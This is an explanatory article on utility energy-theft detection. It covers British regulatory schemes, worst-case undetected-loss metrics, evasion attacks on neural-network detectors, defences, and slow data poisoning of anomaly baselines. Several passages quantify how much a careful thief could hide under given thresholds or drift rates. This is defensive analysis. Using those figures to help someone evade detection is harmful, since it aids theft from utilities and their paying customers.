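The outcome changes if the company can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces a rate slightly above *g* / *F*, and customers believe it, nobody steals. But then every inspection finds nothing, and a manager judged by hit rate or recovered revenue will want to cancel the programme, even though it is preventing theft. The commitment therefore lasts only if someone is willing to keep paying for inspections that find nothing.

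Unlike the customers in the model, most real customers would not steal even if nobody ever checked, and the rest have only a vague idea of the inspection rate. A real company also can't inspect everyone, however common theft becomes. The model's exact theft rate of *c* / *R* is therefore not a reliable prediction. But companies are still tempted to stop looking when inspections find little theft, especially when the company that pays for the inspections doesn't keep the benefit.

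### Britain's central scoring service, 2014 to 2021

Ofgem explained in 2014 that a British supplier that found electricity theft had to report the stolen units to the system that divides energy costs among suppliers. The supplier then became liable for the cost of generating and delivering those units, which all suppliers had shared before the report. A supplier that searched for theft therefore paid for the investigation and might also take on a new bill, while its competitors gained.

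Ofgem planned two remedies, the payments for detection and a central Theft Risk Assessment Service (TRAS). The service would gather information from across the industry and help suppliers decide which customers to investigate. Ofgem assumed that it would raise the share of investigations that found theft only slightly, from 60% to 62%, and that this share would fall with or without the service as suppliers investigated more.

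Ofgem's model suggested that better scores would achieve little by themselves. With the service and stricter audits but no cost-sharing, it predicted that suppliers would detect no theft, because no investigation would pay for itself. Adding cost-sharing and £400 per detection raised the prediction to 28,000 domestic and 3,831 commercial cases a year, though the domestic figure is just the number of payments that Ofgem's budget allowed. The prediction of zero was too pessimistic, since suppliers had reported 18,389 electricity thefts in 2010/11 without any of these measures. But the main obstacle was still that suppliers had too little reason to act on a good lead.

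The model relied on a weak estimate of total theft. Ofgem's draft assumed 80,000 cases of domestic electricity theft at any time. Ofgem raised this to 275,000 after a respondent suggested that all energy theft cost about £500 million a year, half of which Ofgem assigned to electricity.

The service began in 2016. It appears to have no published hit rate, and even the number of thefts that suppliers confirmed while it was running is uncertain. The Joint Office of Gas Transporters' *Shipper and Supplier Theft of Gas Reporting Arrangements* (2019) lists three counts from three sets of reports.

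| Period | Thefts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 to April 2017 | 21,075 | 1,620 |
| April 2016 to June 2018 | 68,068 | 2,520 |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | 4,125 | 190 |

The last count comes from shippers, the companies that arrange for gas to travel through the network, and is about a tenth of the others. The middle count may include electricity. These differences affect detection as well as accounting, because a detector trained on the shippers' records would have labels for only a small part of the theft that suppliers had already confirmed. A joint industry group recommended copying confirmed thefts automatically from the TRAS into the system that divides costs.

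Stay Energy Safe's *The Cost of Energy Theft Affects Us All* puts the number of investigations in the UK at more than 150,000 a year. If suppliers confirmed about 30,000 thefts a year, as the 68,068 implies, roughly one investigation in five found theft, which is far below 60%. This estimate is rough because the two numbers may cover different years and fuels. It also covers all investigations, many of which would have begun with a tip-off or a meter reader's report.

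The contract for the service ran out at the end of March 2021. RECCo, which was taking over the industry's theft rules, decided to review the options rather than immediately buy a like-for-like replacement. But the rules, published by Ofgem (2021), required RECCo's board to procure a TRAS and "thereafter maintain" it.

An independent report gave RECCo five options, costing from under £1 million to over £4 million a year. The most expensive would have cost about as much as the old service. But RECCo doubted it could show that any of them was worth the money without knowing how much theft there was, so it put off the decision and commissioned Capgemini to estimate the total, which was supposed to take eight weeks.

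### Two estimates of total theft

RECCo's plan for the estimate was sensible and used four methods. Two produced independent totals, one for the whole country and one for separate parts of the network. The third extrapolated from past cases, and the fourth projected trends. RECCo also hoped to repeat the estimate later to see whether its measures were working.

The project soon stalled because other organisations had not supplied the data, as RECCo (2021) reported. Capgemini then relied more heavily on confirmed cases.

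This choice may have made a large difference. The expert responsible for allocating Britain's unidentified gas estimated gas theft at about 7.7 TWh in 2021, according to RECCo. Capgemini estimated at most 1.07 TWh, about a seventh as much. The larger figure may be too high if much of the unidentified gas has causes other than theft, and the smaller may be too low if suppliers rarely find certain kinds of theft.

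The estimates for electricity are closer together, but one of them is poorly supported. Capgemini's maximum was 2.8 TWh, while RECCo's estimate was 4.7 TWh. RECCo converted its estimate from Ofgem's figure of £250 million, which was half of the round number that a respondent to the 2013 consultation had suggested.

RECCo (2023) used the Capgemini work to claim that a quarter of a million energy thefts go unreported each year. Suppliers confirmed 16,581 thefts in 2022/23. If both figures are right, suppliers found about 6% of all thefts. Unlike the recall in the worked example, this recall estimate has no meaningful margin of error, because nobody drew a random sample.

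### Missed targets and payments for finding nothing

The incentive scheme set suppliers a joint target of 41,000 confirmed thefts a year, divided among them by market share. According to Ofgem's *Energy theft in Great Britain (GB)* (2023), they confirmed 17,423 in 2021/22 (42% of the target) and 16,581 the following year (40%). Although the scheme covers gas as well as electricity, both totals are lower than the number of electricity thefts alone that suppliers reported for 2010/11. Meanwhile, tip-offs to the charity Crimestoppers rose from about 8,000 to more than 12,000 a year.

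Ofgem blamed the suppliers for missing the target and reminded them that the rules were "not guidelines". One respondent to a later consultation argued that suppliers had missed the target from the beginning because the industry had greatly overestimated theft. The low count of confirmed thefts could mean that suppliers weren't searching hard or that there was less theft to find.

Random inspections could help decide between them. If one home in 150 has stolen energy, 10,000 random visits should find about 67 cases, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 0.8%, which is precise enough to show whether the assumed rate was double the true rate. Britain had a chance to collect similar evidence more cheaply. A respondent to Ofgem's 2013 consultation pointed out that the smart meter programme would allow engineers to check every meter as they replaced it. Customers who refused a new meter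 would have been missed, but engineers would have visited all the others whether or not they were suspected of theft.

Until May 2025, suppliers were paid only for confirmed thefts. Ofgem (2025) then approved paying them for investigating tip-offs as well, whether at a desk or on site, even if they don't confirm any theft. Suppliers also have to report the outcome of every tip-off.

The reasoning resembles the argument for commitment in the inspection game. A supplier that earns money only from successful investigations will avoid doubtful leads. A respondent to the consultation said that suppliers investigated only 37% of tip-offs and confirmed theft in 22% of the ones they investigated, and Ofgem repeated these figures in its decision. By these figures, about 8% of all tip-offs led to a confirmed theft.

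The extra investigations will probably add few cases. If suppliers had investigated all 12,000 tip-offs from the year to April 2023 and confirmed theft at the same 22% rate, they would have found about 1,700 more thefts, or 7% of the shortfall against the target. The real number would probably be lower, because suppliers presumably investigated the best leads first.

The reporting requirement may be more useful in the long run. Results from tip-offs that led nowhere are labels the industry has mostly lacked, and Crimestoppers could use them to learn which kinds of report are reliable. But they won't form a random sample, because the public decides whom to report, and they won't help with thefts that neighbours can't see.

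Paying for visits regardless of the result also creates risks. A supplier could collect the money for a superficial check, and respondents complained that the quality of investigations already varied widely. One feared that suppliers would channel more leads through the tip-off service to qualify for payment. Others worried about how more visits would affect honest households. Ofgem called some of the evidence for the change speculative and asked RECCo to audit the results. It also wanted RECCo and the suppliers to agree on what a robust investigation involves.

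### The Energy Theft Unit and the position in late 2026

A month later, Ofgem approved the Energy Theft Unit, a team of City of London Police officers and support staff. The unit is meant for cases that a single supplier finds too difficult or expensive, such as organised crime. When RECCo asked police forces for data on energy theft in 2022, more than half could not provide any, according to Ofgem (2025).

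The industry committed to at least three years of the unit, at an expected £1.6 million a year. Ofgem accepted a calculation that the unit would pay for itself if it reduced theft by 0.33%. Nobody could tell whether theft had fallen by that much, because RECCo's estimate of the value of stolen energy runs from £457 million to £760 million at autumn 2024 prices, and a 0.33% change is a tiny fraction of that range. The unit will be able to count arrests and convictions, but those depend on how hard it works as well as on how much theft there is.

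The most recent account comes from the Association of Meter Operators, a trade body. Its *Executive Summary* of RECCo's annual report for 2025/26 describes a "successful pilot" of an Energy Theft Enforcement Service, which is probably the police unit under another name, but gives no figures for cases, convictions or thefts prevented. RECCo also increased its support for theft detection and was still developing data-based approaches. The summary mentions no replacement for the central scoring service, whose contract had ended five years earlier.

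The industry may also be losing a place to compare methods. AMO's *REC Moves to Integrate Theft Issues Group into Wider Change Governance Framework* reports a plan to merge the specialist group on energy theft into the general process for changing the rules. Some members objected that companies already shared too little of what they had learned. The UK Revenue Protection Association, which represents theft investigators, shared the concern but accepted the reasons for the merger and offered its own meetings as an alternative.

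## Measuring how much a careful evader can take unnoticed

A company can use random inspections to estimate how much theft a detector has missed. Before sending out any crews, it can also estimate the most a thief could take without raising an alarm.

### Replacing recall with the largest loss

Mashima and Cárdenas (2012), in *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, proposed the first threat model for detecting electricity theft from meter data, and a metric based on it. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The evader in their model uses as much electricity as before but makes the meter report less.

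Cárdenas and Daescu, in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, explain that engineers designed most alarms in industrial control systems for random faults, such as a frozen sensor. A fault doesn't depend on where the alarm threshold is, so recall, the share of faults that cross the threshold, is a good measure of the alarm. But a skilled attacker stays below the threshold, so the paper replaces recall with the damage done by the worst attack that raises no alarm, and weighs that damage against the false positive rate.

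Let *m*ₜ be the electricity a customer uses in period *t*, *a*ₜ what the meter reports and *p*ₜ the price. If *D*(*a*) is the detector's score for the reported readings and τ is the alarm threshold, the largest undetected loss is

*L* = max Σ *p*ₜ(*m*ₜ − *a*ₜ), over all reports *a* with *D*(*a*) ≤ τ.

The tester first uses honest readings to set τ, which fixes the false positive rate. For each honest record, the tester then looks for the worst case, the false report that would save the customer the most without raising an alarm, and averages the losses. This needs no examples of theft, real or simulated, but the measured loss is too low if the tester misses the worst case. The tester can calculate the worst case for a simple rule, but can rarely be sure of having found it for a neural network.

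Mashima and Cárdenas compared five detectors:

- The average detector flags a customer whose average use falls below a minimum, such as the lowest daily average in some earlier period.
- EWMA also tracks an average but gives recent readings more weight.
- CUSUM keeps a running total of shortfalls, so a small drop can raise an alarm if it lasts long enough.
- LOF compares a record with the most similar past records and flags it if it is unusually far from them.
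- ARMA-GLR predicts each reading from earlier ones and tests whether the errors fit theft better than normal use.

Cárdenas and Daescu had six months of real, anonymised meter data. According to Hidstrand's *Energy Theft in the Smart Grid*, they used four weeks for training, calculated the alarm threshold and tested the detectors on the readings that followed. Six months of data can't cover every season of the year, and Hidstrand lists longer datasets and prices that vary with the time of day as future work. Cárdenas and Daescu plot average loss per attack against the false positive rate for all five detectors, so a company can compare them at the number of false alarms it can handle.

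A company can also set a detector's threshold by first deciding how much harm it is willing to accept. Cárdenas and Daescu report that, in a simulated chemical reactor, a threshold below 1.8 kept undetected attacks from raising the pressure above the safe level of 3,000 kPa.

### One home and one alarm threshold

Suppose a home uses 32 kWh a day on average, and an alarm sounds on any day the meter reads less than 60% of that, or 19.2 kWh. A careful thief can take 12.8 kWh a day, or about 4,700 kWh a year, as long as the rule stays the same. If the company keeps recalculating the average from the false readings, the threshold falls and the thief can take more.

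The rule's recall depends on which thefts researchers simulate. It would catch nearly all simulated thieves if each hid 80% of the home's use, but only about one in six if each hid 20%. The careful thief would take 12.8 kWh a day in either case.

The table shows the results at other thresholds, assuming that honest daily use follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 kWh. The simulated thieves report between 10% and 80% of their true use, as in the most realistic of the usual formulas.

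| Alarm threshold | Honest days flagged | Simulated theft days caught | Most a careful thief can take per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of average | 0.8% | 47% | 19.2 kWh |
| 60% of average | 5.5% | 73% | 12.8 kWh |
| 80% of average | 21% | 91% | 6.4 kWh |

A careful thief can still take a fifth of the home's electricity when the detector's recall is 91%, so recall makes theft look more controlled than it is. Limiting the loss to a fifth would also mean flagging an honest home about 77 days a year.

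Researchers have made their simulated thieves harder to catch without making them respond to the detector. *A Novel DDPM-based Ensemble Approach for Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids* (2023) calls its thief "stealthier" because, under one of its formulas, the thief always hides 20% of consumption, while the thief in an earlier study hid between 20% and 90%. In the example home, the stealthier thief would take 6.4 kWh a day, half of what a thief could take under the 60% rule.

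*Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025) varies the share of customers who steal from 5% to 40%, and how often each one tampers. Its system saves power by using a small "watchdog" to control when a larger model runs. A theft too small to trigger the watchdog may never reach the larger model, so the largest loss the full system misses is at least as large as the largest the watchdog misses. Tests on preset thefts don't measure how large that loss can get.

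### When detection and loss give different answers

*F-DETA*, by Badrinath Krishna, Lee and colleagues, reported both the detection rate and the largest loss. It used readings from 500 customers in the Irish trial, with 60 weeks to learn each customer's habits and 14 weeks to test for false alarms.

Two of their detectors came from earlier work. One forecasts each half-hourly reading and flags values outside the expected range. The other adds checks on the average and variability of a set of readings. The new detector sorts a week's readings into ten bands by size and calculates

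*K* = Σ *p*ⱼ log₂(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the share of this week's readings in band *j* and *q*ⱼ is the share in the customer's past readings. *K* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The researchers set the threshold so that either 5% or 10% of the customer's own training weeks would exceed it.

They generated 50 versions of the false readings for each customer and judged the detectors on the version that was worst for the utility. The table shows the results for thieves who under-reported their own use.

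| Detector | Customers whose theft it caught | Largest theft by one customer in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast range | 0% | 2,687 kWh |
| Forecast range, average and variability | 10.8% | 1,541 kWh |
| New detector, 5% setting | 72.6% | 1,541 kWh |
| New detector, 10% setting | 83.6% | 237 kWh |

The new detector's 5% setting caught almost seven times as many thefts as the older detectors, but the largest loss stayed the same because one large customer still escaped detection in at least one of the 50 versions. The 10% setting raised detection by only 11 percentage points but cut the largest loss by 85%. A company that looked only at detection rates might decide that the 10% setting wasn't worth the extra false alarms.

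The largest loss can also be misleading because it depends on a single customer. The 1,541 kWh figure came from the eleventh-largest customer in the sample, who could steal as much in a week as seven of the example homes use. A company with mostly small customers would also need the average or total loss.

Badrinath Krishna and colleagues also tested a fraud in which a customer reports daytime use as night-time use to get a lower price. The two older detectors caught none of it. The new detector, which they adjusted to treat the two price periods separately, caught 73% to 80%. But under every detector, the most any customer could save without being caught was $14.30 a week. Missing every case of this fraud would cost a company less than missing a few large customers who hide most of their use.

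Their scoring mixes two kinds of error. If the new detector flagged a customer's honest week, they counted the detector as having failed for that customer and assumed that the thief took the maximum. This penalises false alarms, but it also counts electricity as stolen when the detector may have caught the theft. Reporting the loss at a fixed false positive rate, as Cárdenas and Daescu proposed, avoids this problem.

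The evader was also designed mainly to get past the two older detectors, so 237 kWh is the most that this evader could take from the customers in the sample. Someone who knew about the new detector might take more. *Evaluating Detectors on Optimal Attack Vectors That Enable Electricity Theft* (2018) extended the work to attacks that maximise fraud while getting past detectors, including fraud by owners of solar panels and wind turbines who exaggerate how much they generate. A detector that looks for low readings would miss that exaggeration because it raises the readings.

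### How neural networks performed against an evader

Li and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy for their best neural network in tests on ordinary simulated theft. They also tested their networks against an evader who tried to report as little electricity as possible while the network still classified the day as honest.

The evader was tested with two levels of knowledge. With full access, the evader knew everything about the utility's network, as a corrupt employee might. Without access, the evader had neither the network nor its training data and relied on substitute networks trained on other records. The tests used 1,000 evasive daily records in each case.

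| Type of network | Ordinary simulated theft caught | Evasive theft caught without access | Evasive theft caught with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (processes readings in order) | 97.6% | 21% | 0.5% |
| Convolutional | 94.8% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward (the simplest) | 83.8% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is recall, calculated from each network's accuracy and false positive rate, so all three columns measure the share of thefts caught.

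The careful evader also paid for almost nothing. Honest records averaged 32.05 kWh a day, but against the recurrent network the evader without access reported an average of 0.28 kWh and the one with access 0.17 kWh. A cruder evader only scaled down the true readings. To pass the recurrent or convolutional network more than 65% of the time, this evader had to pay for over 20 kWh a day and so could steal at most about 12 kWh. The simple 60% rule allows about the same amount of theft, so the networks limited this evader about as well as that rule does.

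These results probably overstate what the evader without access could do in practice. The evader's records came from the same Irish trial as the utility's and partly overlapped with them, and both sides used the same six theft formulas. A real thief's data would probably be less similar to the utility's.

Counting flagged days over a month would also help. If days were independent, the recurrent network would flag the evader without access on about six days and an honest customer on less than one. Counting wouldn't work against the evader with access, because the network would flag that evader less often than an honest customer.

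Even that evader would have trouble passing a simple check on the daily total. A home that normally uses 32 kWh and now reports 0.17 kWh looks empty, and the company could compare the reading with the home's past readings or send someone to see whether anybody lives there. If the company ran the 60% rule alongside the network, a thief could take at most 12.8 kWh a day undetected. A combination of detectors never allows a larger undetected loss than the strictest detector in it would alone, but each detector adds false alarms.

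Li and colleagues note that some evasion is always possible, because a thief who hides a tiny fraction of consumption will almost certainly go undetected. They conclude that a defence should aim to increase how much electricity the evader has to pay for.

### Defences and what the evader knew about them

A defence can look strong if the evader in the test doesn't know about it. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows how a system works, and Li and colleagues cite this principle to justify testing against an evader with full access. The equivalent for a theft detector is to give the evader the finished detector, including its defence and threshold, and measure the loss again.

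Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI*, tested a defence called distillation. They trained one network normally, then trained a second on the first one's probabilities instead of on the labels "honest" and "theft". This tends to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

The share of evasive records that passed the recurrent network fell from 94% to 72% for one kind of evasion, and the average amount reported rose from 3.6 to 4.6 kWh a day. For another kind, the share fell from 77% to 44%. Distillation helped the other two networks more. But Li and colleagues' own evasion method still got past the recurrent network about 70% of the time while reporting less than 4 kWh a day. The evaders in all these tests had no access to the utility's network, so the gains could be smaller against someone who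 knew about the distillation.

An ensemble combines several models so that one may catch what another misses. *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, by Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, describes an ensemble that connects three kinds of neural network in sequence. When evasive records made up 15% of the test data, the ensemble's recall fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, while the best single model's recall fell from 94.1% to 76.7%.

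These averages overstate how well both detectors caught evasive thefts, because most of the thefts in the test were ordinary. If about half the test data were thefts, the figures imply that the single model caught roughly 30% of the evasive records and the ensemble about 75%. The single model's false positive rate also rose from 5.2% to 23.2% as the researchers added evasive thefts, which is puzzling because that rate counts only honest records, so adding thefts shouldn't change it.

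Takiddin and colleagues gave their evader access to a trained model, but it is unclear whether this was the ensemble or one of the single models. If it was a single model, the ensemble may have done better partly because the evader had prepared against a different detector. They also report an average theft of about 5 kWh a day for both ordinary and evasive attacks, so the test measures how often thefts of that size go undetected but not how much an evader could take without being caught.

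A third defence is to train the detector on evasive examples. Li and colleagues note that in image recognition, this works well against evaders who adjust their input once but poorly against those who keep adjusting it. This training can make some theft detectors worse, and even when it helps, some attacks still get through. A detector also learns only from the kinds of evasion its developers include. In a later paper, *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin criticise earlier studies for testing detectors on a single type of attack, which they call unrealistic.

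Checks against other meters, such as the line total, use measurements that the thief may not control. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues proved that an evader who knows about the line total can pass this check only if at least one neighbour's reading is too high, because otherwise the readings would add up to less than the total. The overcharged neighbour may then complain about the bill, and the company can look for unusually high readings as well as low ones.

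In the simulation, the electricity that thieves could move onto 500 neighbours' bills fell from 79,325 kWh a week under the better of the older detectors to 4,129 kWh under the new one. The simulated evader knew about the line total but hadn't adapted to the new detector. The proof also assumes an exact figure for heat loss, so in practice a small theft could go unnoticed without any neighbour paying for it.

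Voltage provides another cross-check. *A Physically Inspired Data-driven Model for Electricity Theft Detection* (Gao, Foggo and Yu, 2019) models the relationship between consumption and voltage for customers on a shared line. Hidden consumption still affects the voltage, and theft pushes the model's errors in opposite directions for dishonest and honest customers. A thief who changed only the consumption readings would not remove this mismatch.

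Researchers were still developing such checks in 2026. *EnThM* uses the grid's hierarchy to verify meter data in real time. How well any such scheme protects against theft depends on which meters an evader can alter. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues assumed that only the substation meter could be trusted. That meter can show that energy is missing from the area but not which street it went to.

Of these defences, the line total has the best evidence of working against an evader who knows about it, because the result follows from arithmetic. Distillation and ensembles helped in the tests, but their gains could shrink once evaders adapt.

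### How many thieves could do this

Few electricity thieves can rewrite every half-hourly reading from a meter, and fewer can tailor those readings to fool a neural network. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues say that thieves almost always steal electricity by tapping power lines. If the meter keeps reporting the usual amount, a detector that relies on its readings can't catch the theft, and the only limit on the loss is how much power the wires can carry. A company losing power this way would gain more from measuring line totals and inspecting connections than from making a neural network harder to fool.

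But thieves don't need the skill themselves if they can buy an altered meter, as customers in Puerto Rico reportedly did. *A Diversity Index based Scoring Framework* points out that organised attackers can falsify the readings of many meters by a small amount each. Small changes are harder to detect, and they can be profitable if altering each meter is cheap.

There is much stronger evidence that people pay for tampering than that they pay for help evading a detector. The altered meters in Puerto Rico typically cut bills by 50% to 75%, so most would have reported less than 60% of normal use. The simple rule in the example could have flagged many of those customers if the company had readings from before the tampering. The sellers either didn't know of such a rule or had no reason to worry about one. The studies of neural networks show what a seller could do in future, but there is little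 sign that sellers have done it yet.

A company can still use the largest undetected loss to estimate how attractive such a service would be. At $0.21 per kWh, the daytime price that Badrinath Krishna and colleagues used, a thief who takes 12.8 kWh a day saves $2.69. Sellers in Puerto Rico charged $300 to $1,000 per home, which the thief would recover in four months to a year. If the company raised the alarm threshold from 60% to 80%, the saving would halve and recovering the cost would take seven months to two years. Some customers would then decide the service wasn't worth buying, though the detector still couldn't catch those who bought it.

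## Updating a detector without learning evasion as normal

When a detector's hit rate falls, the company has to find out why before retraining it. Retraining can adjust the detector to honest customers' new habits, but it can also teach the detector that a thief's readings are normal.

### Why a hit rate falls

Sometimes honest customers' recorded consumption changes. Efficient appliances and solar panels lower it, so more honest homes look suspicious. An electric car raises consumption, which can mask a fall elsewhere in the same home. A price shock can make thousands of households cut back in the same month. Coma-Puig and Carmona, who helped build Naturgy's detector in Spain, give the example of a feature that marks customers who used less than 2,000 kWh in the past year. As homes become more efficient, using that little could become ordinary.

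Thieves may also have changed their methods, as some did in Karachi after insulated cables replaced bare wires. Or the detector may have worked, and the next list has fewer obvious thieves because crews caught them first.

Before considering any of these, the company should check whether its crews made more visits than last year, because that alone could lower the hit rate.

The company in the earlier example had a million customers, 20,000 of them thieves, and its 19,000 targeted visits had a hit rate of 30%. Suppose the rate falls to 20% the next year. The table shows what the company would expect to see in each case.

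| | Honest customers cut their use | Thieves changed methods | Crews caught the easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings across all customers | The typical home's use falls | Little change | Little change |
| Customers above last year's cut-off, scored with last year's model | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Share of random inspections that find theft | Unchanged | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| Independent total | Unchanged | Unchanged or higher | Lower |

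Meter readings are the easiest evidence to get because they need no inspections. Thieves make up only 2% of customers here, so even if all of them halved their recorded use, the average would fall by about 1%. A fall of 10% must come mostly from honest customers. This reasoning fails in places like the outlying parts of Lubumbashi, where most customers steal.

Fewer customers score above the cut-off both when thieves evade the detector and when it helps reduce theft, so the scores can't be used to tell which has happened. Random inspections can in principle distinguish the two, but 1,000 inspections are too few. If no new thieves replaced the 5,700 that crews caught, those inspections would find about 14 thieves instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

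The independent total is more useful. If each thief takes 1,500 kWh a year, stopping 5,700 of them saves 8.6 GWh out of 30 GWh. An error in the heat-loss estimate matters less when the company compares two years than when it measures total theft, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out. The company also has to count the power that solar panels feed into its lines, or new panels will distort the comparison.

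The causes often occur together. A price shock can lead honest households to use less electricity and others to steal it. The company would then see typical use fall while losses rise, and would need to adjust the detector for the honest households' lower use and look for new thieves.

### The retraining dilemma

A detector that never changes becomes outdated. Naturgy's model used to rely on whether a customer had a smart meter, which was informative when only some customers had one. Coma-Puig and Carmona say that the feature later became unnecessary. *Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks and Counter Defense Mechanisms for Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2018) notes that most customers' consumption is non-stationary, meaning that its average or variability changes over time. It therefore considers ARMA, a standard forecasting model, poorly suited to detecting theft.

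A detector that keeps relearning what is normal can come to accept a thief's falling readings as normal. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a customer's reported use falls by 20% or more from one month to the next. A customer whose true use is steady but whose reported use falls by 5% a month never sets it off. After *n* months the meter reports 0.95ⁿ of true use, which is 49% after 14 months.

A detector with a fixed baseline would flag this customer in month five, when reported use reaches 77% of its original level. If the home actually uses 32 kWh a day, the customer would have hidden about 670 kWh by then, and about 4,100 kWh after 14 months.

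Other baselines fall in between. The table assumes that true use is constant and that the alarm always sounds at a 20% fall.

| What the company compares this month with | When a 5% monthly fall sounds the alarm | Fastest steady fall the alarm misses | When that fall takes reported use below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | Never | Just under 20% a month | Month 4 |
| Average of the last 12 months | Month 6 | About 3.3% a month | Month 21 |
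| Same month last year | Month 5 | About 1.8% a month | Month 38 |
| Fixed baseline | Month 5 | None | Never |

A longer memory slows the thief down, but only the fixed baseline permanently limits the theft, to 20% of the home's use. However, the fixed baseline also causes more false alarms over time. If efficient appliances cut honest homes' consumption by 3% a year, the typical honest home would trigger the fixed alarm in year eight.

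### The theory of slow poisoning

In computer security, poisoning means deliberately feeding a detector data that shift what it treats as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this can happen to a simple detector. The detector averages its past records to find a centre and flags any new record further from the centre than a set radius. It adds the records it accepts to the average.

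Kloft and Laskov proved that the most damaging record is one right at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction the attacker wants the centre to move. They assume that the attacker knows the model exactly and can add records but not change old ones. Let *n* be the number of records the detector starts with, *i* the number of poisoned records and *D* the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the detector remembers everything,

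*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

If it keeps only a fixed number of records, *n*, replacing an old one whenever a new one arrives,

*D* = *i*/*n*.

Suppose the detector holds one year of daily records and every new record is poisoned. With a fixed window, moving the centre by one radius takes a year and moving it by five takes five years. With unlimited memory, moving it by one radius takes at least 1.7 years and moving it by five takes at least 147. But unlimited memory prevents the detector from adjusting to honest change, because each new record counts for less.

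Changing which old record the detector drops doesn't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov tried dropping the one most similar to the new record, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned records. When the records had many features, it moved about as fast as under the simpler rules.

They also tested poisoning on real web traffic, using 20 kinds of attack against a detector trained on 250 normal requests. An attacker who controlled all the new data had to replace at most 35% of the training records before the detector accepted the attack.

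The outlook is much better for the detector if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the new data. Honest records then keep pulling the centre back, and on average it never moves further than

ν / (1 − ν).

How far thieves can move the detector's centre depends heavily on whether a company builds one model per customer or one shared model. In a per-customer model, a thief supplies all the readings for their own baseline, so ν, the fraction of readings that come from thieves, is 1 and there is no limit. In a shared model where 2% of customers steal, the centre would move by about 2% of the radius even if every thief pushed in the same direction. If 75% of customers steal, the limit is three radii.

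A shared model needs a large radius because honest homes vary so much. A thief with a big house could therefore hide a lot of consumption and still look like an honest customer in a small flat. A company could use both shared and individual models, with the shared one limiting how far any individual baseline can move.

### Contaminated data in theft detection

Mashima and Cárdenas had raised the problem for electricity theft by 2012, and Hidstrand lists contamination attacks among the topics in their work. Contamination can also begin before the detector is in use. Suppose the household that uses 32 kWh a day is already hiding 40% of its use when the company records its baseline. An alarm set at 60% of the baseline would then sound at 11.5 kWh instead of 19.2, and the household could hide 20.5 kWh a day without triggering it, instead of 12.8.

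Poisoning can also widen the range of readings that a detector accepts. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a detector that monitors 200 houses together and learns its upper and lower thresholds from past data. False data from some meters during training pushed the thresholds apart, which made later thefts easier to miss. The researchers changed how the detector learns its thresholds so that a few extreme readings can't widen the range as much, but this method can't identify a false reading that looks ordinary.

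A detector trained on inspection results learns to treat thieves as honest if the company labels uninspected customers as honest. Slowly falling readings alone don't cause this error. Suppose 500 households buy the same altered meter, and crews have inspected 20 of them and confirmed theft every time. If the company labels the other 480 honest, the detector learns that the meter's pattern of readings means theft only 4% of the time.

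*Robust Electricity Theft Detection against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2021) found that training on false labels worsened the performance of both simple models and deep neural networks. When Takiddin and colleagues later combined poisoning with other attacks, an ensemble's performance fell by 5.3%, compared with 15.7% to 18.5% for single models. Ensembles may therefore reduce the effect of bad labels, but they still learn from them.

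### The delay between a theft and its label

A company can label a theft only after it shows up in the readings, a crew visits and someone records the result. By then the thieves may have switched methods. If the number of people using a new method doubles every six months and labels arrive a year late, the training data reflect a quarter of the current number.

The delay also makes theft look rarer in recent months than it was. If crews catch 28% of thieves a year, they will have confirmed about 3% of the thefts that began last month and 28% of those that began a year ago. Confirmed thefts plotted by starting date would appear to fall even if theft were steady. A company that labels all other customers honest would mislabel the most thieves in the newest data, which it most needs for learning about new methods of theft.

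Naturgy runs campaigns every month and adds the results to its training data. When Coma-Puig and Carmona described the system in 2019, it was trained on about two years of results. For each inspected customer, it trains only on the customer's profile in the month of the visit, so a theft found in July 2018 doesn't label the same customer's 2016 profile as theft. From the following month, the model can use the theft as a feature in the customer's history.

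Late detection also costs money. Spanish rules at the time let the company bill for at most one year of unrecorded energy, so it could not recover the first two years of a three-year theft.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep an old version of the model unchanged and score every customer with both it and the new one. The customers worth checking are those the old model flags and the new one doesn't. Some will be honest people with efficient appliances, and others may be thieves whose readings the new model has learned to treat as normal. Inspecting a few of these customers at random would show which is more common.

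The company can reduce false alarms from the frozen reference by adjusting it for changes that most customers share. If honest use in an area has fallen by 10%, the company lowers each baseline there by 10%. The customer whose reported use falls by 5% a month would then trip the alarm in month seven instead of month five, but honest homes that followed the general trend would not trip it. The adjustment is safe only where most customers are honest.

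The company could also limit how fast a baseline moves. With a limit of 1% a month, the same customer would trip the alarm in month six. A thief who stayed just above the falling threshold would need almost four years to get reported use below half, compared with four months under the month-on-month alarm. An honest household that installs solar panels would trip the alarm too, but the company could reset the household's baseline after checking the panels' registration.

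Companies can also hold back data until they have verified them. The check has to come from something other than the detector, such as an inspection or an independent total, because the detector never flags a careful evader's readings. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues describe how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, has placed meters at key points on its lines to check whether customers' readings add up. Lines with little unexplained loss are a better source of normal readings than lines with a lot, though even the low-loss lines may have thefts that a neighbour is paying for.

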